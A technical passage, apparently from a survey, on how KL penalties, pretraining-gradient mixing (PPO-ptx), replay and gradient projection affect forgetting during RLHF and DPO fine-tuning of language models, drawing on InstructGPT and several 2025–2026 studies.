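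The paper's main text adds that changing the reference from PPO's initial model to GPT-3 "gives similar results". This suggests that the sweep used the fine-tuned initial model and that GPT-3 was a variation, but the appendix describes the same sweep as using GPT-3. On either reading, the researchers tried both reference models and neither solved the problem.

A β of 2.0 is a very strong penalty. At the optimum, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/2.0), or 1.65, compared with exp(50) at the default β of 0.02. If the rewards of GPT-3's responses were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy's divergence from GPT-3 would be σ²/(2β²). For σ = 1, that is 0.125 nats over a whole response, so the optimal policy would answer the training prompts almost as GPT-3 does. Either the run stopped well short of that optimum, or the model behaved like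 GPT-3 on the training prompts but not on the benchmarks.

A penalty this strong would be impractical even if it worked. When Ouyang and colleagues varied β while mixing pretraining text into the training, labelers rated the responses highest when β was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly when it was 0 or 2.0.

The experiment covers only one small model and two benchmarks. InstructGPT's policies also started from fine-tuned weights, so the base-model anchor had to restore abilities that supervised training might already have damaged. At 1.3 billion parameters, the SFT baseline scored 36.9 on SQuADv2 without worked examples, compared with 52.0 for GPT-3 and 45.4 for the PPO model. At 175 billion parameters, however, the PPO model scored lower than the SFT baseline. The reinforcement-learning runs started from a different SFT model, so the baseline scores only approximate their starting performance.

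Lower scores may also exaggerate the loss of ability. Both benchmarks use F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and a short expected one. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that replied "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" would be correct but score about half the maximum F1. A policy that had learned to answer in full sentences could lose points even if its reading comprehension had not declined.

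### Why the penalty may have failed

Ouyang and colleagues stress the importance of pretraining data but do not test why the penalty fell short. We can only infer possible explanations from the method.

The penalty depends only on the policy's responses to the reinforcement-learning prompts. InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers. In the similar set of prompts used for the reward model, 45.6% asked for text generation, while only 2.6% asked questions about supplied material and 1.9% asked the model to extract information. The model uses the same weights for all these tasks, so an update that improves story writing can also change how it answers questions about a passage. The penalty reflects that change only to the extent that it shows up in responses to the customers' prompts.

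Suppose 3% of the prompts ask about a passage, and the policy drifts by 1 nat on those prompts and not at all on the rest. The average divergence is 0.03 nats, so the penalty is 0.0006 points of reward at β = 0.02 and only 0.06 points even at β = 2.0. Drift on a type of prompt that never appears in training adds nothing to the penalty at any β.

Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning undoes supervised fine-tuning slowly, because a policy that starts from SFT weights rarely samples typical base-model text. Raising β 100-fold also makes the random variation that the penalty adds to each response's score 100 times larger. The standard run had only 500 batches of 512 responses, and the researchers could not take much larger steps, because PPO without pretraining text diverged at learning rates above about 0.000008. A run that started from GPT-3 and used it as the reference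 would help distinguish the explanations, because it would have no fine-tuning to undo.

The direction of the KL divergence may matter too. Suppose GPT-3 responds to some kind of prompt in a useful but uncommon way 10% of the time, and the policy stops doing so but keeps its other responses in the same proportions. The reverse KL is −ln(0.9), or 0.105 nats, which lowers the reward by only 0.002 points at the default β. The forward KL would be infinite, because the policy never produces responses that the reference still does. Reverse KL therefore does little to protect uncommon behaviour at ordinary settings. This is a weaker explanation for the run at β = 2.0, where losing the behaviour would lower the reward by 0.21 points.

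### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

More recent studies measure how far a model drifts during training and how much it forgets. Even if models that drift less also forget less across training runs, this does not show that penalising drift prevents forgetting. A penalty could reduce the measured drift without protecting the abilities that usually decline as drift increases.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give the strongest evidence for the first claim. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. They varied the settings across dozens of models to compare the two methods at the same accuracy on the new task, then measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. The supervised models lost earlier abilities as they improved on the new task, while the GRPO models, which were trained without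 a KL penalty, lost almost none.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed many more runs than was practical with language models, so they built a small artificial task. They trained a three-layer network on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. When a picture showed an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer, and likewise for odd digits. Many different policies could therefore be perfectly accurate, as in language tasks where many responses are acceptable. The researchers collected about 500 runs and intermediate checkpoints for each training method.

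Shenfeld and colleagues measured drift as the forward KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over the new task's inputs. In the small image network, a quadratic curve based on this measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), which is the figure often quoted. Reverse KL did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language-model runs, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71, and they attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

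One experiment tested whether staying close to the starting network causes less forgetting. For each digit, the researchers calculated the distribution of correct labels closest to the starting network's predictions, then used supervised fine-tuning to train the network on labels drawn from that distribution. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as the reinforcement learning had. These results suggest that forgetting depends on which of the many acceptable solutions a model learns, and that solutions closer to the starting model cause less of it. However, the researchers obtained a nearby solution by changing the training labels, which is a different intervention from adding a KL penalty.

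Shenfeld and colleagues also checked whether forgetting was only a matter of format. They compared how the starting model and the trained models internally represent random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56, although both had learned the new task about equally well. Supervised fine-tuning evidently changed more than the style of the answers. It showed the same trade-off on chemistry questions at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not remove the problem.

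### The starting point acts as an anchor

Reinforcement learning can stay close to the starting model even without a KL penalty because it trains on the policy's own responses. Each update changes the policy by reweighting responses it already produces. Supervised fine-tuning instead moves the model towards the distribution of the demonstrations, which can be very different from its own.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a stronger result for right-or-wrong rewards. Under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with no penalty converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the initial policy. This resembles Dymetman's result for a vanishing β, with the initial policy replacing the reference. The theorem requires a mathematically convenient family of policies, which a neural network generally does not provide, so it explains a tendency but does not guarantee the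 outcome of a real run.

This tendency complicates the case for a base-model anchor. If a run starts from the SFT model, training on its own responses tends to keep it near that model, so abilities that supervised fine-tuning weakened tend to stay weak. A base-model reference pulls the policy in another direction. *RL's Razor* can obscure this distinction because it uses "base model" for the model before the new training, which in its language experiments was already instruction-tuned. Its results show that staying close to the initial policy is associated with keeping that policy's abilities, but they don't show that pulling an SFT policy back towards the pretrained model would recover the pretrained model's abilities.

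### Does the penalty add anything?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the penalty directly. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 instruct models with up to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following explicit instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They then measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks and on tests of mathematics and safety. GRPO showed about the same balance of learning and forgetting with a KL coefficient of 0.05 as with no penalty, except when they trained the Llama models to follow instructions.

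The researchers also compared GRPO with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Self-SFT used correct responses from the starting model, and ordinary SFT used correct responses from a much larger Llama model. The table shows each smaller model's forward KL from its starting point on the new task, followed by the percentage points it lost on other tasks (negative if it improved).

| Model and new task | Self-SFT: KL, loss | SFT: KL, loss | GRPO: KL, loss |
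|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4, 6.9 | 61.1, 26.2 | 2.6, 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 | 4.1, 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7, 25.3 | 1254.7, 24.2 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 | 1.5, 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

GRPO drifted the least and forgot the least in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. Drift was much worse at ranking the two supervised methods, since the one that drifted further forgot more in only two of the six rows. Across all their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting. The 0.96 in *RL's Razor* is a share of variation explained, so the closer comparison is 0.52 squared, or 0.27, although this assumes a straight-line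 relationship and the 0.96 comes from a quadratic curve.

The correlation of 0.52 may understate how well drift predicts forgetting within a single task. KL values are far larger on Countdown than on general knowledge, and combining tasks with such different scales weakens the correlation. But comparisons within each row avoid this problem and still show that drift alone does not determine forgetting.

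Chen and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's lower forgetting mainly to on-policy data, which are responses sampled from the current policy. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that lacks GRPO's comparison against a group average, also led to little forgetting, although the model learned less. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on general knowledge, it lost 38.5 points on other tasks with SFT and nothing with either reinforcement-learning algorithm. SFT also improved when the model generated new training responses at the start of every pass through the data. Self-SFT, which used responses from the starting model alone, still caused losses.

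Shenfeld and colleagues also concluded that on-policy data reduces forgetting. On the chemistry questions, training only on the policy's own correct answers worked much like GRPO, while an offline method that learned from both correct and incorrect answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The two groups disagree on whether KL divergence explains the benefit of on-policy data.

The comparison of GRPO with and without a KL penalty is good evidence that the penalty is not the reason reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. It is weaker evidence that a penalty cannot help, because most of these runs had almost no forgetting to prevent. The runs also used simple correctness checks as rewards. A learned reward can push a model further from its starting point, and PPO did lower InstructGPT's benchmark scores.

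### When reinforcement learning does forget

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on five tasks in sequence, covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They argue that earlier studies made forgetting look too mild, partly because some used datasets several years older than the models, so the models may have seen similar material in pretraining. All five of their own datasets date from 2025. On these tasks, standard reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting, and GRPO's KL penalty failed to prevent it and made new tasks harder to learn.

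Their explanation is the mismatch of prompts suggested earlier for InstructGPT. GRPO measures KL on inputs from the current task, but forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on previous tasks. They prove that if K is the forward KL between the old and new policies over a whole response to an old task's inputs, and B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, then

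change in average reward on the old task ≤ B · √(K/2).

With rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats on the old task guarantees that performance there changes by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. The bound is therefore useful only for very small divergences, and it does not imply that a large divergence must cause forgetting. It also does not apply to divergence measured on other inputs, which is all that an ordinary KL penalty controls. Luo and colleagues accept that drift on the new task can be a proxy for drift on old tasks when the tasks are similar enough.

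This qualification helps to reconcile their findings with *RL's Razor*. Without a drift penalty, a run that changes the model a lot on one task will often change it a lot on others, so either measurement can predict forgetting. A penalty on the new task alone can break that connection, because it can reduce measured drift by limiting changes in the policy's answers to the new prompts while updates to the shared weights still change its answers to old ones. *RL's Razor* cites InstructGPT as evidence that KL regularisation reduces forgetting, but InstructGPT's sweep of KL penalties showed at best a partial recovery, even with a very strong penalty.

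The theory of forgetting also depends on whether old behaviour appears in training. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan represent a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour, where w is the share of old behaviour. Suppose that the two kinds of behaviour never overlap and that supervised fine-tuning uses only new data. Apart from a term for how well the model imitates the new behaviour, the loss is

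−ln(1 − w).

This is 0.69 when w is one half, 0.11 when w is a tenth, and zero only when the old behaviour is gone. Training therefore removes the old behaviour even if the model could represent both kinds of behaviour perfectly. If a fraction λ of the training data shows old behaviour, the best w is λ instead of zero.

With reverse KL, when the target distribution gives old behaviour a share α, the optimum keeps exactly that share, and learning the new behaviour barely disturbs the old one if the two are far apart. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan present this as a model of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and it shows how an anchor could protect old abilities. But the protection follows from the assumption that the target already contains the old behaviour in the right proportion. They also find that in TTT-Discover, a recent method with a KL anchor, a penalty that is too weak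 still lets the higher-reward behaviour take over completely.

The mixture describes a single distribution of outputs, while a language model has a separate distribution for every prompt. In an RLHF run on customers' writing requests, a base-model reference defines a target for responses to those requests but not for SQuADv2 passages, which never appear. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan similarly note that a small batch can by chance contain no old behaviour even when the target includes it. Replaying old examples does not change the optimum in the reverse-KL case, but it prevents these gaps in training.

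The prompts on which the penalty is measured may therefore matter more for preserving capabilities than the choice between a base and an SFT reference. The CoKL experiments described earlier support this, since penalties applied to mathematics problems preserved much of the smallest model's mathematical ability during chat training. A base-model anchor might work the same way if developers also applied it to prompts or text that exercised the abilities at risk. None of these newer studies tested this with a pretrained base model as the reference and an SFT model as the starting point.

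When old data is unavailable, Luo and colleagues propose restricting the weights instead of the outputs. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization, records which weights moved most during each task and penalises further changes to them during later tasks. It assumes that the old behaviour depends most on these weights, which their theory supports only under simplifying conditions. They report less forgetting than with standard reinforcement learning at three model sizes. The method needs a record of earlier training, so it would be hard to apply to a base model whose developer released only the final weights.

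## Mixing pretraining gradients into the updates

InstructGPT's KL penalty applied only to responses to customers' prompts, and few of those prompts used the reading and translation skills that the model was losing. To address this, OpenAI kept the penalty and added some ordinary pretraining to every reinforcement-learning update, a method called PPO-ptx. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained this way. The method restored most of the lost benchmark scores but also brought back some of the base model's faults.

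### One update, two gradients

Ouyang and colleagues maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · E_pretrain[ log π(x) ].

The first term averages the usual penalised reward over the policy's responses to customers' prompts. The second averages the policy's log-probability over passages from GPT-3's pretraining data. The coefficient γ sets the strength of the second term and is zero in plain PPO.

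In each round, the policy generates 512 responses. The reward model scores them, the code subtracts the KL penalty, and PPO splits the batch at random into eight minibatches of 64. For each minibatch, the code computes the PPO gradient, which is the change in the weights that raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected. It then draws passages at random from the pretraining data and computes the gradient that makes those passages more likely, as in pretraining. It multiplies this second gradient by γ, adds it to the PPO gradient and updates the weights.

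OpenAI used γ = 27.8 and β = 0.02, but the two numbers are not on the same scale, because β multiplies a log-ratio between two models and γ multiplies the log-probability of a passage. The optimizer, Adam, also rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a larger γ mainly changes the direction of the step. More of the step goes towards predicting web text and less towards earning reward.

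### A forward KL from the corpus

The pretraining term is also a KL penalty in disguise. If D is the distribution of pretraining text, then

E_D[ log π(x) ] = −H(D) − KL( D ‖ π ),

where H(D) is the entropy of the corpus. Training cannot change H(D), so raising the average log-probability of the passages is the same as lowering the forward KL divergence from the corpus to the policy. The full objective is therefore the reward minus two penalties, which differ in several ways:

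| | KL penalty | Pretraining term |
|---|---|---|
| Text it covers | The policy's own responses to training prompts | Passages from the corpus |
| What it keeps the policy close to | A frozen model | The corpus itself |
| Direction | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
| Pull at the start of a run | None, if the policy starts as the reference | Some, if supervised training has changed the model |
| Extra requirement | A second model in memory | The corpus, and more training computation |

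The forward KL protects uncommon text more than the reverse KL does, for the reason given in the previous section. If a small part of the corpus is in French, for example, the forward KL keeps growing as French text becomes less likely under the policy, while the reverse KL soon levels off.

The difference in inputs probably matters more. A KL penalty towards the base model directly opposes the reward, because both apply to the same prompts and the base model often does not answer them. The pretraining term mostly applies to other text. A sufficiently flexible model could satisfy both the reward and the pretraining term by answering customers' instructions as the reward model prefers and continuing web pages as the base model would. In practice the two tasks share weights, so they still interfere with each other.

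This also explains how PPO-ptx can add text that the policy did not write without the forgetting that such text often causes. Chen and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's low forgetting to its use of on-policy data, and pretraining passages are not on-policy. But the base model has already learned to predict these passages, so on average they barely change a model that is still close to it. The base model has not learned to predict another model's demonstrations in the same way.

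PPO-ptx would also be a good test of Shenfeld and colleagues' rule that drift on the new task predicts forgetting. If the pretraining term works as described, two runs could drift equally far on customers' prompts but forget very different amounts.

### InstructGPT's recipe

The runs lasted 256,000 episodes (one response each) and used eight pretraining passages per episode, about two million in total. Ouyang and colleagues report that training the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for the SFT model and 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. If every passage filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, the pretraining passages alone took about 50 petaflop/s-days, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. On that assumption, most of the computation in InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage went into further pretraining.

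The researchers chose γ by testing a range of values on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. When γ was 20 or above, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP recovered. Even a very strong KL penalty towards GPT-3 had not restored them. The reward on held-out prompts fell as γ rose, and some benchmarks were more sensitive to γ than others. The exact value of γ hardly affected labelers' ratings, and 27.8 worked well from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters.

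They kept γ fixed while choosing the number of pretraining passages per episode. Using more passages makes the pretraining gradient less noisy without giving the pretraining term more weight. With four passages per episode, the policy often became worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. With 32, labelers' ratings looked better in preliminary experiments, but training took several times as long. They chose eight as a compromise, which doubled the training time compared with plain PPO.

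The pretraining term also made training more stable. Plain PPO diverged at some learning rates where PPO-ptx did not, and PPO-ptx was generally less sensitive to the learning rate. But the term protected benchmark scores less well in longer runs. When the researchers doubled training to 512,000 episodes on the smallest model, with three random seeds, the scores on both benchmarks started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

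InstructGPT's reference policy was an SFT model trained with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The researchers had compared one and two passes over the demonstrations, each with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining data. Only the 10% mix stood out, although the final models did not seem very sensitive to the choice. They also chose the learning rate for this stage to get a low loss on both the demonstrations and held-out pretraining text. InstructGPT's policy was therefore tied to pretraining text weakly through its reference and more strongly through the added term.

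### What came back and what did not

The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. Few-shot prompts include worked examples, and zero-shot prompts do not. The translation score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. CrowS-Pairs measures the model's preference between two versions of a sentence that differ in the social group they mention. The score is the entropy of that preference in bits, so 1 means no preference.

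| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

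Plain PPO lost about 18 points on few-shot SQuADv2, and PPO-ptx recovered all of them. It recovered about three quarters of the loss on few-shot DROP and on translation, but only 15% of the loss on zero-shot DROP.

Most of the losses that remained were already present after supervised fine-tuning. On zero-shot DROP, the SFT model scored 11.7 points below GPT-3, and PPO-ptx scored slightly lower still. On translation and zero-shot SQuADv2, PPO-ptx scored about two points above the SFT model and three to five below GPT-3. On these tests, the pretraining term reversed most of the losses from reinforcement learning but not much of the losses from the supervised stage. This conclusion is approximate because the SFT scores come from the baseline, not from the model that the reinforcement learning runs started from.

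Part of the decline in the zero-shot DROP score probably came from the format of the answers. With four worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored as well as GPT-3, so it could still read the passages and do the arithmetic. Mixing in pretraining text would do little to correct the format, since that text rarely shows answers in the format a benchmark requires.

HellaSwag and CrowS-Pairs, where the recovery was complete, both use the probabilities that the model assigns to given sentences. The pretraining term trains these probabilities directly. DROP and the translation test score text that the model generates in response to a request, which the term affects only indirectly.

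On CrowS-Pairs, the pretraining term also restored the base model's spread of probability when sentences had no instruction in front of them, but not when they followed an instruction. The figures in the table are for sentences without an instruction, which look like ordinary pretraining text. When the researchers added an instruction to complete the sentence politely, respectfully and without bias, entropy was 0.362 for GPT-3, 0.270 for plain PPO and 0.243 for PPO-ptx.

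This matters for the choice of anchor because developers who want the base model's calibration or diversity usually want it in an assistant's answers. On this evidence, mixing in web text mainly preserves the base model's behaviour on web text. However, the test is narrow, and on Winogender, a similar test about gender and occupations, entropy partly recovered under PPO-ptx even with the instruction (0.796 for GPT-3, 0.527 for PPO and 0.696 for PPO-ptx).

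### The cost in truthfulness

On customers' prompts, labelers rated PPO responses about equally with the pretraining term (PPO-ptx) and without it. The exception was that PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger model sizes on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

Mixing in pretraining gradients caused the clearest drop in performance on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods. In one version, the prompt tells the model to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, then gives six sample questions and answers. With this prompt, the 175-billion-parameter PPO model's answers were true 94.4% of the time, compared with only 61.0% for PPO-ptx.

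Declining to answer counts as true on this test, so PPO-ptx might have scored lower merely because it declined less often. The paper also gives the share of answers that were both true and informative, which makes it possible to check:

| Answers (%) | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 24.2 | 20.6 | 58.8 | 31.5 |
| True but uninformative | 19.6 | 64.6 | 35.6 | 29.5 |
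| False | 56.2 | 14.8 | 5.6 | 39.0 |

PPO-ptx's share of uninformative answers was only six percentage points lower than PPO's, but its share of false answers was 33 points higher. Most of the additional false answers replaced true, informative ones.

A likely reason is that this test looks like web text. The internet has many lists of questions and answers that repeat popular misconceptions, and the pretraining term trains the model to predict them. The term probably did not weaken everything the model learned from the reward, because labelers did not rate PPO-ptx's responses lower than PPO's.

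Mixing in pretraining gradients reduced truthfulness much less with other prompts. With the sample questions but no instruction, 71.2% of PPO-ptx's answers were true, compared with 75.5% for PPO. With the instruction alone, PPO-ptx gave fewer true answers (81.5% compared with 87.9%) but more that were both true and informative (49.4% compared with 38.2%), because PPO declined to answer so often.

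The pretraining term reduced truthfulness more in small models. At 1.3 billion parameters, with both the instruction and the samples, GPT-3's answers were true 33.5% of the time and PPO's 80.7%, but PPO-ptx's only 32.2%, so the pretraining term cancelled the whole improvement.

Toxicity did not return in the same way. When the prompt asked for respectful text, the largest models' automatic toxicity scores were 0.233 for GPT-3, 0.205 for PPO and 0.196 for PPO-ptx. Whether a fault of the base model returns seems to depend on how closely the situation resembles pretraining text and how strongly the reward opposes the fault there. Ouyang and colleagues suggested filtering the pretraining text in the mix but left this for later work.

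### From web text to chosen examples

Several developers adopted the method in 2023. Researchers training assistants from 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models added the same term to protect language skills and knowledge. Alibaba's developers used a pretraining gradient for their first Qwen chat models, but found it less useful than OpenAI had. It needed far more pretraining data than PPO data, and its coefficient interfered with learning from the reward when too large and barely reduced the alignment tax when too small. They also reported that, with their reward model, the KL penalty alone was enough to protect common sense and reading comprehension, though not mathematics or programming. OpenAI had found the KL penalty inadequate for reading comprehension, so the need for a pretraining term probably varies with the model and the reward.

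By 2025, the term "PTX loss" was no longer used only in its original sense. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time, trained by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task together. To keep the model from forgetting valuable data during this stage, its developers added what they called a PTX loss. The paper reports that this loss used hand-selected, high-quality samples rather than random web text.

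Replacing web text with chosen examples leaves the formula unchanged, but the term then pulls the policy towards those examples instead of the distribution that the base model learned. This is supervised fine-tuning continued during reinforcement learning, and the base model no longer plays any part in it.

Chosen examples are also more likely to overlap with the prompts that the reward covers. To see what happens then, take a single prompt for which a fraction d(y) of the examples give response y. At the optimum, the quantity

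r(y) − β · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + γ · d(y)/π(y)

is the same for every response. Compared with the ordinary tilted policy, each response in the examples receives a bonus of γ · d(y)/π(y). The bonus grows without limit as the response becomes rarer, so the policy can never drop it entirely.

In the four-response example, the SFT anchor at β = 0.5 left the good but uncommon answer B at 7%. If the chosen examples always give B for this prompt, B's optimal probability rises to 14% at γ = 0.05 and 44% at γ = 0.5. Unlike a KL penalty, the γ term can restore variety that the SFT reference has lost, if the data include the missing answers.

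The term raises the probability of the example answers whether or not they are good. If the examples always give the padded answer C, which earns less reward than B, the probability of C also starts at 7% and rises to 13% and 43%. When people choose the data by hand, the quality of the result depends on how well they choose, much as it does in supervised fine-tuning.

The same calculation shows why web text that overlaps with the prompts can bring back a base model's faults. Suppose the corpus contains this prompt, followed by the base model's mix of responses, 75% of which are the non-answer D. Even at γ = 0.05, the probability of D rises from 0.03% to about 1.8%.

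### A supervised term in DPO

A supervised term is also added to DPO, but for a different reason. The DPO loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, relative to the reference, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability drops more. A common remedy is to add the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred responses, which directly rewards the model for keeping them likely.

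Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured what such a retention term protects. He trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer questions about companies' financial filings, using

loss = DPO loss + 0.5 · supervised loss on the preferred response,

with both losses averaged per token. The reference was an SFT model trained on 862 examples from the same field. The 647 preference pairs were of two kinds. In 200 of them, the rejected response called the wrong software tool. In the other 447, the preferred response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one a shortened version without its figures and dates. Yuan trained on 549 of the pairs, including 171 of the tool-calling ones, and held out the rest.

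The term kept the log-probability of the preferred responses, the text it covered, almost exactly at its value under the reference. The log-probability of the rejected responses fell by about 14 nats per token, and this fall accounted for more than 96% of the growth in the gap between the two.

Yuan then tested three tasks that require answers in an exact format, with 160 questions each and eight training runs. The table gives the average change from the SFT model.

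| Task | Pairs of this kind in training | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in log-probability of the right answer (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a filing | None | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Calling a tool | 171 | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | None | −30 | −1.47 |

Keeping the probability of the preferred responses high did not prevent a severe drop in performance on a task that those responses did not resemble. The lack of training pairs for that task does not fully explain the drop, since the extraction task had none either and lost almost nothing. Yuan notes that at least half of the extraction questions concerned companies and sections that also appeared in the preference data. He also observes that the answers in the worst affected task, which are single short labels, were the least like the long answers that dominated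 training, but he does not claim a cause from three tasks.

The experiment had no run without the retention term, so it does not show how much damage the term prevented. It also changed only 0.034% of one small model's weights. Its scoring does show, though, that formatting differences can inflate measurements of the alignment tax. Partway through training, measured accuracy on the extraction task fell to 61.6%, mostly because the model wrote "Item 1" where the answer key had "1", or the reverse. Once Yuan counted these as equal, accuracy was 98.8%.

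### Removing a conflict instead of adding a gradient

PPO-ptx adds a pretraining gradient to preserve old abilities and uses γ to balance it against the reward. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose removing the parts of the new gradient that would disturb those abilities. They class PPO-ptx as rehearsal (or replay), the mixing of old material into new training. They note that rehearsal can reduce forgetting but requires computation and a well-chosen mixture.

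Their method relies on a first-order approximation. If a small update changes the weights by Δ, the loss on some general data changes by about ⟨g_ref, Δ⟩, where g_ref is the gradient of that loss and the brackets denote the inner product. The change is zero if Δ is at right angles to g_ref. The method therefore computes gradients on a few sets of general data, forms a set U of perpendicular unit vectors that span them, and replaces the safety gradient g with

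g − U(Uᵀg).

If g is (3, 4) and the general data's gradient points along the first axis, the update uses (0, 4). The model still learns from the second component, and its loss on the general data stays the same to first order.

Adding the pretraining term can recover abilities that an earlier stage damaged, whereas projection only removes a component and so can at best keep those abilities at their current level. Projection also discards the first component even when it would have improved the general abilities. However, it avoids the main drawback of a large γ, which is that the added gradient can outweigh what the developer wants the model to learn.

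Sun and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models for safety on 10,000 examples, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They compared the standard procedure with two remedies, mixing in 10,000 general instruction examples and projecting the gradients. They also tried a third remedy, averaging the old and new weights. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, SimpleQA measures short factual answers, and IFEval measures instruction following. Higher scores are better on all four.

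| Model and training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 44.83 | 16.00 | 3.33 | 64.33 |
| Standard safety training | 95.53 | 65.80 | 0.53 | 51.94 |
| With general data | 73.16 | 35.20 | 3.49 | 56.93 |
| With projection | 97.14 | 63.60 | 3.03 | 63.96 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, before | 56.59 | 15.80 | 1.90 | 67.28 |
| Standard safety training | 99.87 | 59.40 | 0.28 | 43.25 |
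| With general data | 75.73 | 17.60 | 4.05 | 59.15 |
| With projection | 94.48 | 45.80 | 3.28 | 57.67 |

On Llama, general data protected the old abilities slightly better than projection did, but it removed nearly all of the safety improvement on WildChat. Projection kept most of the old abilities and most of the safety improvement. On Qwen, projection was better than general data, or nearly as good, on all four tests.

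The comparison may be unfair to mixing in general data. In the supervised stage, mixing it in raised the number of training tokens from 4.0 million to 25.2 million, so the general examples supplied more than five times as much text as the safety examples. A smaller share of general data might have protected the old abilities while reducing safety less, just as a smaller γ would. The mixture more than doubled the training time, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes, while projection took 2 hours 56 minutes.

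Projection protects only the abilities that its general data cover. With DPO on Qwen, ordinary training cut the SimpleQA score from 3.33 to 1.57. With projection, the score fell to 1.94 when the general data came only from a helpfulness dataset, and to 3.17 when they came only from a truthfulness dataset. The gradients used for projection also go out of date as the weights change. When the researchers computed them only once, the SimpleQA score was no better than without projection. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning or DPO on instruction-tuned models, so they do not show whether projection would outperform PPO-ptx in reinforcement learning.

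### Replaying the starting model's own behaviour

A developer who works from someone else's released weights usually has no access to the pretraining corpus. One solution is to let the model supply the text. If π₀ is the starting model and training raises the likelihood of text sampled from it, then

E_π₀[ log π(y) ] = −H(π₀) − KL( π₀ ‖ π ),

which is the earlier identity with a model in place of the corpus. Replaying a model's outputs is therefore a forward-KL anchor to that model, and the model itself can be deleted from memory once it has written the text. Here the choice between base and SFT references becomes a choice of which model writes the replay data. Samples from a base model preserve its range of continuations, faults included, while samples from an SFT model preserve an assistant's habits.

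The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using replay to preserve an assistant rather than a pretrained model. The developers started from Nemotron 3 Super, a model with openly available post-training data, and mixed three kinds of replay into the data for their new tasks: ordinary conversations generated by the unmodified model, long reasoning traces generated by the same model, and a sample of its original post-training data. They value the generated text because they can target it at the particular abilities they want to keep. None of the replay is web text, although the report calls Nemotron 3 Super the "base model".

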